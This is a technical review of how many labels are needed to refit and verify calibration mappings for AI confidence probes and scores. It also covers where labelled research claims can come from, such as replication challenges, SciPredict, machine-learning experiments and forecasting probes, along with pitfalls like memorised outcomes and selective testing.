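If a probe still ranks claims well in a new domain but gives the wrong probabilities, one can refit the calibration mapping on labelled claims from that domain. These labels are expensive, so it is useful to know how few are enough. The available experiments suggest that a few dozen labels often correct the worst errors, and that about 100 can bring the ECE below 0.1. Showing that the refitted probabilities are accurate takes many more labels.

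Most of these experiments calibrated scores other than a probe's, such as a model's stated confidence, its token probabilities or the output of a separate model. Their label counts should still be a reasonable guide for probes, because the statistics of fitting a mapping are the same for any score between 0 and 1. How badly a mapping fails without new labels depends more on the type of score.

### Refitting for hidden-state probes

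There seems to be little published work on recalibrating a hidden-state probe with a few labels from a new domain. The closest example is *Have I Seen Enough?*, where probes predict whether a video has shown enough evidence to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the transferred probe had an ECE of 0.81 and was only 14 percent accurate at its original threshold. Choosing a new threshold with labels from the benchmark raised accuracy to 87 percent. Judging by these figures, though, only about 14 percent of the cases were positive, so always predicting "not enough evidence yet" would be about as accurate.

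New labels helped these probes only when the base rate had changed. When the base rate already matched the original data, refitting on the new labels slightly reduced accuracy, presumably because a mapping fitted to a small sample replaced one that was already about right. According to the paper, a user may not know which situation applies. The labels can help determine this, since even 50 are easily enough to distinguish a base rate of 15 percent from one of 50 percent.

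Other probe results are less direct evidence. Platt scaling for the medical probes used examples from the same exam as the test set. Xi and colleagues mapped a model's confidence scores onto the range of values of their probe's scores, keeping the model's own ranking. This cut ECE from 0.096 to 0.047 on familiar data but left it at about 0.23 on other datasets.

### Sixteen local labels

Afrin and Shihab ran the largest direct comparison between carried-over and refitted mappings, using stated confidence as the signal. Eight small open models acted as judges. Each read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then gave a number from 0 to 1 for how correct that answer was. The questions came from eight domains, including word problems, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions, with 40 items in each.

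The researchers split each domain's labelled items into sets of 24 and 16. For each transfer, they fitted mappings on the source domain's 24 items and a local mapping on the target domain's 16, then tested every mapping on the target's 24. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains give 448 transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which a mapping gave a worse Brier score than the judge's raw score did.

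| Mapping | Labels used | Mean Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, one source | 24 source | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 source | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with base-rate correction | 24 source | 0.437 | 0.49 |
| Temperature scaling, one source | 24 source | 0.267 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling, seven other domains pooled | 168 source | 0.251 | 0.17 |
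| Platt scaling, target | 16 target | 0.278 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling, target | 16 target | 0.243 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that the harm rate is 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the source but 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels. This comparison changes both the labels and the type of mapping. Using target labels reduces the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, a difference well within the uncertainty. Much of the harm therefore comes from transferring a Platt mapping in particular. Its intercept is fitted to the source's base rate and carries that rate over to the target, whereas temperature scaling has no intercept.

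Even the best mapping, temperature scaling on target labels, is only slightly better than giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.243, compared with 0.25. The judges often gave extreme scores and ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, so most of the benefit of scaling probably came from pulling their scores towards 0.5.

Mappings carried over from the source domain did more harm to better judges, which are the more relevant ones for research claims. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299. Platt scaling from the source raised it to 0.317 on average and worsened it in 55 percent of transfers, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, went from 0.232 to 0.284 with the source mapping and to 0.180 with the mapping fitted on target labels.

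Each result is very noisy because each domain has only 24 test items. Afrin and Shihab measured ECE with four bins of six items, so even a perfect mapping could have a measured ECE of about 0.16 by chance. Temperature scaling on target labels had a measured ECE of 0.254.

For a mapping fitted on the target, the 448 transfers give only 64 distinct results, one for each combination of judge and domain, because the mapping doesn't depend on the source. The harm rate of 0.09 comes from 6 harmful cases among these 64, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.24. The result still held in further tests, with a harm rate of 0.05 on answers from another model and at most 0.16 when the researchers split the items differently.

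### Corrections without target labels

Importance weighting failed in this experiment because the domains had no usable overlap. The classifier separated source from target perfectly, and it gave all the source questions about the same low chance of belonging to the target. After Afrin and Shihab capped the weights and rescaled them to average 1, the weights were nearly equal, so the weighted mapping was almost identical to the ordinary one.

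The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which meant that the weighting had done almost nothing, although such a high value would normally be reassuring. On an artificial shift that the researchers designed for it, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using the true weights. A user should therefore check the overlap as well as the effective sample size.

The base-rate correction failed because the real domain changes were not label shifts. On an artificial label shift, the EM algorithm lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, although knowing the true base rate would have lowered it to 0.173. On the real domains, its estimates also relied on only 16 scores and a Platt mapping fitted with 24 labels, which may have added to the error.

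Pooling domains did much better. Temperature scaling fitted on the seven other domains had nearly the same mean Brier score as when fitted on 16 target labels, but the pooled fit did harm almost twice as often. The judges tended to be overconfident in every domain, which a single temperature can correct. Someone with no labelled research claims could therefore start with a temperature fitted on many varied domains, which is safer than a Platt mapping fitted on trivia alone.

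Pooling across models is less promising. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, calibrated the stated confidence of 11 open models on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA. Across 14 combinations of model and task that temperature scaling could handle, mean ECE was 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one temperature per task, and 0.072 with one per combination.

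### From thirty to a thousand labels

The number of labels needed depends on how poorly calibrated the scores are initially. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) studies this with AlphaFold, a family of AI systems that predict protein structures. AlphaFold gives each predicted protein complex a score between 0 and 1 called ipTM, which estimates structural similarity and is not meant as a probability of success. The paper compares predictions with experimentally determined structures using a quality measure called DockQ, and fits separate isotonic mappings for reaching acceptable (at least 0.23), medium (at least 0.49) and high quality (at least 0.80).

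They fitted these mappings on 5,496 predictions for a general collection of complexes, then applied them unchanged to 304 complexes from another database. At the acceptable and medium thresholds, the mappings gave worse probabilities than the raw score. The mappings were better only at the high threshold, where the raw score was furthest from the actual success rate.

Sagadinov and colleagues then refitted the mapping on 5 to 90 labelled complexes from the new database and tested it on the rest. At the high threshold, even 5 labels gave substantially better probabilities than the raw score. At the other two thresholds, where the raw score was already fairly accurate, refitting with about 30 or more labels reduced ECE, and the Brier score improved more slowly.

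In a much larger collection of antibody complexes, fifty labelled predictions were enough to beat the raw score at every threshold. The gains levelled off at around 500 to 1,000 labels, and increasing the number to 10,000 made almost no further difference. Labels beyond the first 1,000 or so would probably be better used to train a probe that ranks more accurately.

The best evidence about language models comes from a model that, like a probe, is trained to predict whether answers are correct. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate language model to read a question and an answer and output the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, without using those models' hidden states.

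Hayes and colleagues tested it on answers from four models it had never seen, where its average ECE was 0.259. With 100 labelled answers from each model, Platt scaling reduced this to 0.076 and isotonic regression to 0.058. They also withheld whole subject areas from training, which is more like a move from trivia to research claims. The ECE in the unseen areas was 0.271. With about 100 labels from those areas, Platt scaling reduced it to 0.050 and isotonic regression to 0.080.

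AUROC was lower in unseen subject areas than for unseen models, and refitting the mapping could not restore the lost ranking accuracy. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise users to refit the mapping if the ranking is still accurate, and otherwise to retrain the scoring model.

### Asymmetric transfer

Ma and colleagues calibrated confidence scores on mathematics problems, using the average probability of the tokens in a model's final answer. The raw scores were badly overconfident, but about 50 labelled problems were enough to improve calibration substantially. GSMHard, a harder version of GSM8K, needed fewer labelled problems than GSM8K.

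The difference comes from how often the models make mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B gets 82 percent of GSM8K right but only 35 percent of GSMHard, so a random sample of 50 answers contains about 9 errors on GSM8K and about 33 on GSMHard. Confident errors reveal overconfidence, so refitting corrects it with fewer labels when the sample contains more of them. If many of an AI's research claims turn out to be wrong, refitting may take fewer labels than it does for trivia questions.

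Ma and colleagues also transferred isotonic mappings between GSM8K and GSMHard. The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B. The local mappings used all 7,473 available labels for GSM8K and all 919 for GSMHard.

| Test set | Raw score | Mapping from the other dataset | Local mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |

The raw scores are too high on both datasets, but by much more on GSMHard. The mapping fitted on GSM8K reduces the error on GSMHard but still leaves a large one, because it doesn't lower the scores enough. The mapping fitted on GSMHard lowers GSM8K scores far too much. By the same reasoning, a mapping fitted on trivia would probably remove only part of a probe's overconfidence about harder research claims.

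Changing the model can harm calibration even more than changing the dataset. When Ma and colleagues took a mapping fitted for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and applied it to Llama's answers on the same dataset, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624. A mapping may therefore need refitting whenever the model changes, even if the type of claim stays the same.

A mapping fitted in one domain can work well in another if the scores are wrong in the same direction in both. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested three signals: how confident an answer's wording sounds, its token probabilities, and how often repeated answers agree in meaning. They fitted Platt mappings on MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 or TruthfulQA and applied each to all three datasets. Calibration improved on average for every signal and every pair of datasets.

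A mapping fitted on another dataset sometimes worked better than one fitted on the target dataset. With agreement between repeated answers as the confidence signal, the mapping from TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for MMLU's own mapping. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset with only slight miscalibration provides little signal for fitting a mapping, while one with a stronger bias in the same direction produces a stronger correction.

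This is encouraging but doesn't contradict the failures elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues measured calibration after another model had rewritten each answer to express the corrected confidence, so the rewriting also affected the results. They compared against uncorrected scores, and badly calibrated scores can improve and still have a large error. A user also needs some labels to find out whether the scores in a new domain are too high or too low.

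### Why simpler mappings need fewer labels

Every parameter of a mapping has to be estimated from the labels, and the estimate contains noise. If the chosen type of mapping can represent the true curve, fitting k parameters on n independent labels increases the expected cross-entropy on new answers by about

k / (2n)

compared with the best mapping of that type. With 100 labels, this cost is 0.005 for temperature scaling and 0.01 for Platt scaling. With 16 labels, it is about 0.03 and 0.06. The formula is accurate only for large samples, and the true cost with 16 labels can be considerably higher.

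Even a single parameter is hard to estimate from a very small sample. Suppose a group of claims have similar scores, 80 percent of them are right, and refitting the mapping only requires shifting their logits to match that rate. With n labelled claims, the standard error of the shift is 1 / √(n × 0.8 × 0.2), which gives the following approximate ranges.

| Independent labels | 95 percent range for a true probability of 0.8 |
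|---|---|
| 16 | 0.54 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

Sixteen labelled examples can be enough to correct a probability that should be 0.8 but is given as 0.3, but they are too few to reliably distinguish 0.8 from 0.7. Small samples therefore help most when the original scores are very wrong.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, so it usually needs more labels. But the results with *Pinocchio* show that it can beat Platt scaling with as few as 100 labels when the score's errors don't follow a logistic curve. Sagadinov and colleagues also got useful isotonic mappings from about 30 labels.

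A mapping can also have too few parameters. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 but its accuracy is below 0.5, no temperature can calibrate it. Shen proves that its ECE must be more than 0.5 minus the accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 22.4 percent of TruthfulQA right, so its ECE can't fall below 0.276. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.283, and Platt scaling, which can shift the scores, gave 0.060. This limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations of model and task.

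This could easily happen with research claims, because an AI may be confident about most of its hypotheses when fewer than half are true. A sensible compromise for a small sample is to fit only the intercept and leave the slope at 1. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) uses this one-parameter mapping to recalibrate classifiers that detect emotions in text. The mapping needed about as many labels as Platt scaling and followed the same pattern on each dataset.

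The sample must also contain both right and wrong answers. If 90 percent of claims are right, a random sample of 16 has a 19 percent chance of containing no errors. Platt scaling would then push every probability towards 1 unless a penalty stopped it. On one of the emotion datasets, where positive labels are rare, small random samples often failed for this reason. When the researchers made sure that the sample contained both classes, 25 labels came close to the performance of the full set. On another dataset, a larger sample hardly reduced the remaining error, so a shortage of labels was not the problem there.

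One can choose research claims by score before checking them, but not by whether they are right. Labelling similar numbers of claims with low, middling and high scores covers the whole range and makes it more likely that the sample includes both true and false claims. Selecting by score alone doesn't distort the mapping, because it doesn't change the share of claims that are right at each score. Deliberately adding known errors would distort it by changing the base rate, and the mapping would then need the odds correction.

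### Several claims from one paper

The label counts above assume that each label provides independent evidence. Labels for claims from the same paper often don't, because a bug in the code or a badly chosen control can make several of the claims wrong. The claims may also share a subject that the AI understands unusually well or badly.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent labels that n claims are worth. If each paper contributes m claims and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two claims from the same paper, it is

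n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between labels from the same paper is 0.5, 100 claims from 10 papers are equivalent to about 18 independent labels, and 100 claims from 50 papers are equivalent to about 67. The correlation for AI research claims is unknown, so the safest plan is to label one or two claims from each of many papers.

The antibody training set contains 269,105 predictions but only 7,045 distinct complexes, or about 38 predictions for each. Sagadinov and colleagues note that the effective sample size is closer to the number of complexes. Their finding that 50 labelled predictions are enough therefore depends on how many different complexes those predictions cover.

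The split between fitting and test data must also keep related claims together. If claims from one paper appear in both sets, the test results will look too favorable. Hayes and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by keeping all the models' answers to a question in the same set.

### Fitting and verifying

Verifying a mapping takes far more labels than fitting it. Fitting assumes a simple shape for the curve, so it can use all the labels together to estimate one or two parameters. Verifying the result without that assumption requires enough labels in each range of scores to measure accuracy there separately.

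With n independent labels in a bin whose true accuracy is p, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For an accuracy of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

Checking a bin takes about 385 labels if its accuracy is 0.5 and about 73 if its accuracy is 0.95. Checking ten bins spread evenly from 0 to 1 would take about 2,600 labels, whereas about 100 can be enough to fit a reasonable mapping.

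Comparing two sets of scores can also take many labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that, in one case, it took about 750 labels to confirm that a base language model had a lower ECE than its instruction-tuned version. This comparison shows which model is better calibrated, but not whether either is well calibrated.

Afrin and Shihab designed a certificate for the more modest task of proving that a mapping has failed. It starts from the bound that compares the change in accuracy between domains with the change in the mean score, then subtracts a margin for sampling error. The margin depends on

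ε = √(ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / (2n))

where K is the number of mappings under test, δ is the permitted chance of a false result and n is the number of labels in a domain. With six mappings and δ = 0.05, getting ε down to 0.05 takes 1,266 labels per domain.

Even 1,266 labels in each domain are too few for the certificate to detect most failures, because it subtracts ε four times for the source and twice for the target, a total of 0.30. In simulations, it detected none of the failing mappings with up to 256 labels per domain and only 13 percent with 1,024. With the 16 labels available for each real target, it rejected none. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a small number of labels is better used to refit the mapping.

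The certificate is inefficient partly because it compares both domains. The calibration error on the target is at least the gap between accuracy and mean score there, and one can estimate that gap from target labels alone. With 1,024 labels and the same type of statistical bound, the deduction for all six mappings would be about 0.10, compared with 0.33 for the certificate. Both this simpler test and the certificate miss errors that cancel out on average.

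A large failure can show up with far fewer labels if one accepts an ordinary margin of error instead of a strict guarantee. Suppose a trivia probe's mean score on 50 new claims is 0.8, but only 25 of the claims are right. The margin of error for the accuracy is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.3 is very unlikely to be chance. If 38 of the 50 had been right, the probabilities might be accurate, or they might be wrong in ways that 50 labels can't detect.

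Shen's results show the difference between fitting and verifying on the same data. With 200 labelled questions per task, Platt scaling reduced the ECE on new questions to below 0.1 for 21 of the 22 combinations of model and task. Shen then used the same labelled questions to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95 percent certainty, at most 20 percent of answers would be wrong. Only three combinations had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10 percent.

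Some models failed because they made too many errors or ranked their answers badly, which more labels wouldn't fix. Sample size also mattered. Qwen2.5-14B got only about 8 percent of the science questions wrong and still didn't pass the 10 percent limit. If 16 of 200 answers (8 percent) are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 12 percent. Allowing for the choice among several thresholds widens the range further.

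These guarantees also apply only to the domain that supplied the labels. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, the error rate exceeded 20 percent by 1 to 31 percentage points for all five models tested. A guarantee obtained on one kind of research claim would likewise not apply to another kind.

Testing a mapping on the same labels used to fit it gives a biased estimate of its performance. Cross-validation is a good way to use a small set of labels for both fitting and testing. Five-fold cross-validation divides the labelled papers into five groups, fits the mapping on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set once. The combined results estimate how well a mapping fitted on about 80 percent of the labels performs, and the final mapping can then be fitted on all the labels.

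Verification also takes fewer labelled examples if the user has only one decision to make. Someone who plans to rely on claims that score above 0.9 doesn't need to know whether a score of 0.4 is accurate, and can check only a fresh random sample of the claims above 0.9. If 45 of 50 independent claims are right, one can be 95 percent confident that at least 80 percent of such claims are right. Estimating the share to within 5 percentage points would take about 139 claims.

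## Where labelled research claims can come from

Refitting a calibration mapping takes perhaps 100 labelled research claims, and checking the result takes more. Someone has to establish whether each claim is true without relying on the AI's confidence. The closest existing collections are replications of published findings, predictions of laboratory results, and machine-learning experiments that AI systems propose and run. Forecasting questions about news events provide the nearest test of a probe on unsettled questions, though they aren't research claims.

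### Replications of published findings

The Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge in 2025. Competing teams built automated systems that scored each published claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. A replication attempt on a new sample of data then determined each claim's label. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, a research programme on the social and behavioural sciences, and those in the third from a replication project on health behaviour.

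| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of scores | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

These figures use each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they are somewhat flattering.

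A Brier score of 0.25 is what a system gets by giving every claim a score of 0.5, since the squared error is then 0.25 whether or not the claim replicates. COS explains the teams' results by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

calibration = Σ (n(b) / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))²

resolution = Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − π)²

uncertainty = π(1 − π)

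The bins b and the other symbols are the same as for ECE, and π is the base rate. The split is exact if all scores in a bin are equal. The calibration term measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates are from the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the claims.

In the earlier example of 200 answers, those that scored 0.9 were right 70 percent of the time, those that scored 0.6 were right 50 percent of the time, and the base rate was 0.6. The calibration term is (0.2² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.025, resolution is 0.1² = 0.01, and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.255. Perfect recalibration removes only the calibration term of 0.025.

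A system that always answers with the base rate has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when half the claims are true, and it was between 0.247 and 0.249 in all three rounds. A score just below 0.25 therefore shows almost no knowledge about individual claims. COS wants systems to score below 0.20 consistently, which would take a resolution of about 0.05 even with perfect calibration. A system could reach that resolution by dividing the claims into two equal groups, one with a replication rate of about 72 percent and the other about 28 percent.

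The published rates for the top and bottom fifths give a rough estimate of resolution if the middle three-fifths are treated as one group. The estimate is almost zero in the first round, 0.020 in the second and 0.010 in the third. Resolution halved from the second round to the third, even though the gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank by less than a third, because resolution depends on squared differences.

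Calibration also got worse in the third round. COS suggests that the teams had learned the replication rate of the earlier rounds and anchored on it, which made their predictions about 10 percentage points too high. If otherwise calibrated scores are all 0.1 too high, the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. That would offset all of the estimated resolution and leave a Brier score of about 0.249, which is consistent with only about half the teams beating 0.25. The source of the claims had also changed, and with only 41 claims, chance alone could move the replication rate by 15 points either way. Still, this is a realistic example of a mapping losing its value when the field and base rate change.

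Three earlier systems built with SCORE data did no better than the first-round teams. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched the distribution of expert judgements modestly well but failed to separate replicable claims from the rest. The researchers had designed the systems to predict what experts would think of a claim, so they have the same problem as a probe that measures endorsement instead of truth.

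### Laboratory experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent papers in physics, biology and chemistry into 405 prediction tasks. Each task describes an experiment and asks for its result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The correct answer is the result reported in the original paper. Experts set the acceptable range for numbers and wrote the criteria that a separate language model used to grade explanations. Building the dataset cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task.

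Fifteen language models got between 14 and 26 percent of the tasks right, compared with about 20 percent for human experts working in their own fields. The experts and models also rated each task from 1 to 5 for feasibility (how predictable the result was without running the experiment) and for their confidence. The table shows accuracy at each rating when neither had extra background information. A dash means GPT-5.2 gave that rating to at most one task.

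| Rating | Experts, by feasibility | Experts, by confidence | GPT-5.2, by feasibility | GPT-5.2, by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 12% | – | – |
| 2 | 6% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 17% | 16% | – |
| 4 | 27% | 29% | 23% | 24% |
| 5 | 76% | 30% | 34% | – |

The experts' feasibility ratings predict their accuracy well. With background information, the experts' accuracy rises to 80 percent on the tasks they rated most feasible, although only 49 tasks have this rating. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models can't tell when they are likely to be right, because the models' accuracy stays near 20 percent whatever ratings they give. This is a good description of o3-mini, which was right 21 percent of the time at confidence 4 and 19 percent at confidence 5.

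GPT-5.2 is a partial exception. Its confidence has a resolution of about 0.005, the same as the experts' confidence, while the experts' feasibility ratings have a resolution of about 0.05. The experts' advantage is therefore in recognising which experiments are predictable, and they were little better than GPT-5.2 at judging whether their own answers were right. Even with perfect recalibration, GPT-5.2's confidence would have a Brier score of 0.159, only slightly better than the 0.163 it would get by always giving its base rate.

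The experts' feasibility ratings also predict which tasks the models get right. Someone checking an AI's research claims could therefore ask an expert how predictable each result is and use the answer alongside the probe score. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date, but the tasks could be reused with models whose hidden states are available.

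### Machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning experiments are the easiest source to expand, because an AI can propose a change, run it and measure the result within minutes. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues collected 288 proposed changes from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. The changes modify working solutions to eight past competitions on the website Kaggle, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. They asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five language models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change.

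After the researchers excluded failed runs and missing predictions, 269 ideas remained. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, so its predictions and the actual changes shared about half their variance. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of ideas, and the other models did so for 69 to 78 percent. About 43 percent of all the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would be right about 57 percent of the time.

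A stronger baseline predicts the direction from the instruction given to the model that proposed the idea. About 67 percent of the ideas meant to improve the score did so, and about 81 percent of those meant to worsen it failed to improve it, so this baseline would be right about 74 percent of the time. The predictors did not see the instruction, but part of their success may come from recognising which ideas were meant to worsen the score.

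Bansal and colleagues asked for scores, not probabilities, so their study has no ECE, but it does give evidence about the size of the predictions. They fitted a line that gives the predicted change for each actual change. Its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the other four models, and they conclude that every model underestimates large changes. But someone deciding whether to run an experiment has the prediction and wants to know the actual change. The line that gives the actual change for each predicted change has a slope equal to R² divided by the published slope, which is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the others. The actual change is therefore on average only 60 to 80 percent of the predicted one. Both results can hold because the predictions contain errors. The second matters more for calibration, and it means that the predictions are too extreme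 and should be scaled down.

One could get labels for a probe by asking each model how likely an idea is to improve the score and saving its hidden states. Saving hidden states requires open weights, and the two open models in the study, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were the worst predictors, with R² values of 0.18 and 0.13. Accuracy also varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on classifying dog breeds, so hundreds of ideas from eight competitions provide far fewer than hundreds of independent labels.

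*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses a larger collection of more than 2,600 records from nine research environments, covering the training and use of language models. Producing the records took over 171,000 H100 GPU hours, or about 66 hours per record. Giving a model knowledge from past experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and new outcomes in the same environment by 0.27. *TasteVal* (2026) also asks models to predict experimental scores. It uses at most ten experiments from each research run, which is a sensible way to limit correlated labels.

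### Probes on forecasting questions

Sarfati and colleagues used questions from news reports for their forecasting probes. The questions have short answers, such as the court where a hearing will take place. Most prompts include up to five retrieved articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a probability, and another language model later compares the answer with the outcome.

For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the researchers trained probes on one forecast for each training question and tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 other questions. About 37 percent of this model's forecasts are right. Its probe combines hidden states from many tokens at layer 21 of 36, using both their individual values and how they vary together. For the two GLM models, the researchers trained probes on 11,835 forecasts and tested them on 2,960. They did not fit a separate calibration mapping to any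 of the scores.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For the Eternis model, the probe ranks forecasts no better than the stated confidence does. Its advantage in ECE might also disappear if the stated confidence were recalibrated. This happened in a separate mathematics test by Sarfati and colleagues, who used a model trained to state calibrated confidence. After recalibration, the stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

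The GLM results are better evidence that hidden states add information, because no increasing mapping of the stated confidence could match the probe's AUROC. Some of the reasoning texts already contained a draft answer or probability, which could have helped the probe. After the researchers removed these, the probe's advantage in AUROC was still 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air but fell to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a 95 percent interval that just included zero.

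The Eternis probe's calibration weakened when the source of the questions changed. Its ECE was 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, although it still beat the stated confidence on both. Moving from news forecasts to research claims would be a much larger change.

It is also unclear how much of the probe's signal would carry over to research claims. The Eternis model was right on 86 to 94 percent of questions when a retrieved article mentioned the correct answer, but on only about 30 percent when none did. Probes that read the hidden states before any reasoning ranked forecasts about as well as the final probe. These early probes may largely detect whether the articles settle the question, and no article can settle the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run.

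### Remembered outcomes

A model may have read about an outcome that it is supposed to predict. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model this as a pull towards the truth:

P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y

Here P_honest is the forecast the model would make without the leak, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), and w is the strength of the memory. The leak multiplies the error by 1 − w, and so the squared error by (1 − w)². Even a weak memory can therefore make a forecaster look much better than it is. With w = 0.5, the model gets 75 percent of the improvement in Brier score that full memory would bring.

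Memory of results also distorts a calibration mapping. Suppose that without memory, a model would give each claim in a group a probability of 0.6, and 60 percent of the claims are true. If memory has weight w = 0.5, the model instead gives the true claims 0.8 and the false ones 0.3. A mapping fitted to this group will convert 0.8 to 1. If the model later gives 0.8 to new claims whose results it can't remember, and 80 percent of them are true, the mapping will be overconfident. A probe trained on the original group may learn to detect recall, which is useless for new findings.

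The usual check for memory compares a model's performance before and after its training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this cannot separate memory from background knowledge. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because they had more background knowledge about the period near the cutoff. One better method is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) also tests memory by giving models only a date and asking about an outcome, so that they have no evidence to reason from.

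The simplest protection is to use only claims settled after the model's release. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that stated cutoffs are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting when told that its cutoff was November, although this may have been a guess. If one can't wait for outcomes after the release, they recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. Web search must also be off or carefully restricted, since search engines often return pages with incorrect dates.

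A collection that meets this standard for one model may not meet it for a later one. SciPredict uses papers published after March 2025, too late for the models it tested to have been trained on them, but later models may have been. Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments, but on old, public competitions. One experiment added a column recording the username of the person who had given away a pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, close to the actual 2.75, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. Opus may have reached its prediction by reasoning or by recalling a discussion of the competition.

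### Which claims get tested

Researchers don't choose claims for testing at random. They may test the most promising ideas, or they may try to replicate findings they doubt. For claims with the same score s, the effect on the labels is

odds among tested claims = odds among all claims × P(tested | true, s) / P(tested | false, s)

Suppose 40 percent of the claims with a score of 0.7 are true, and researchers test 60 percent of the true ones but only 30 percent of the false ones. The odds that a claim is true are 2:3 among all these claims but 4:3 among the tested ones, so 57 percent of the tested claims are true. A mapping fitted to the tested claims would give 0.57 where the correct probability is 0.40. If researchers mostly test doubtful claims, the mapping will give probabilities that are too low.

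The way ideas are selected can change the base rate substantially, as it did for the machine-learning ideas. The base rate in the study was 43 percent, but it would have been about 67 percent if the models had tried only to improve the score, ranging from 52 to 88 percent depending on which model proposed the ideas. Correcting the odds for a change from 43 to 67 percent would raise a probability of 0.6 to about 0.8. However, ideas chosen to fail probably differ from ideas that were meant to work but failed, so the change is unlikely to be a pure label shift.

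Published sources are also selective. Paleka and colleagues note that news reports mostly describe events that happened, so questions written from them afterwards can reveal the answer. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate. SciPredict has a similar problem because its tasks cover only experiments that somebody considered worth publishing.

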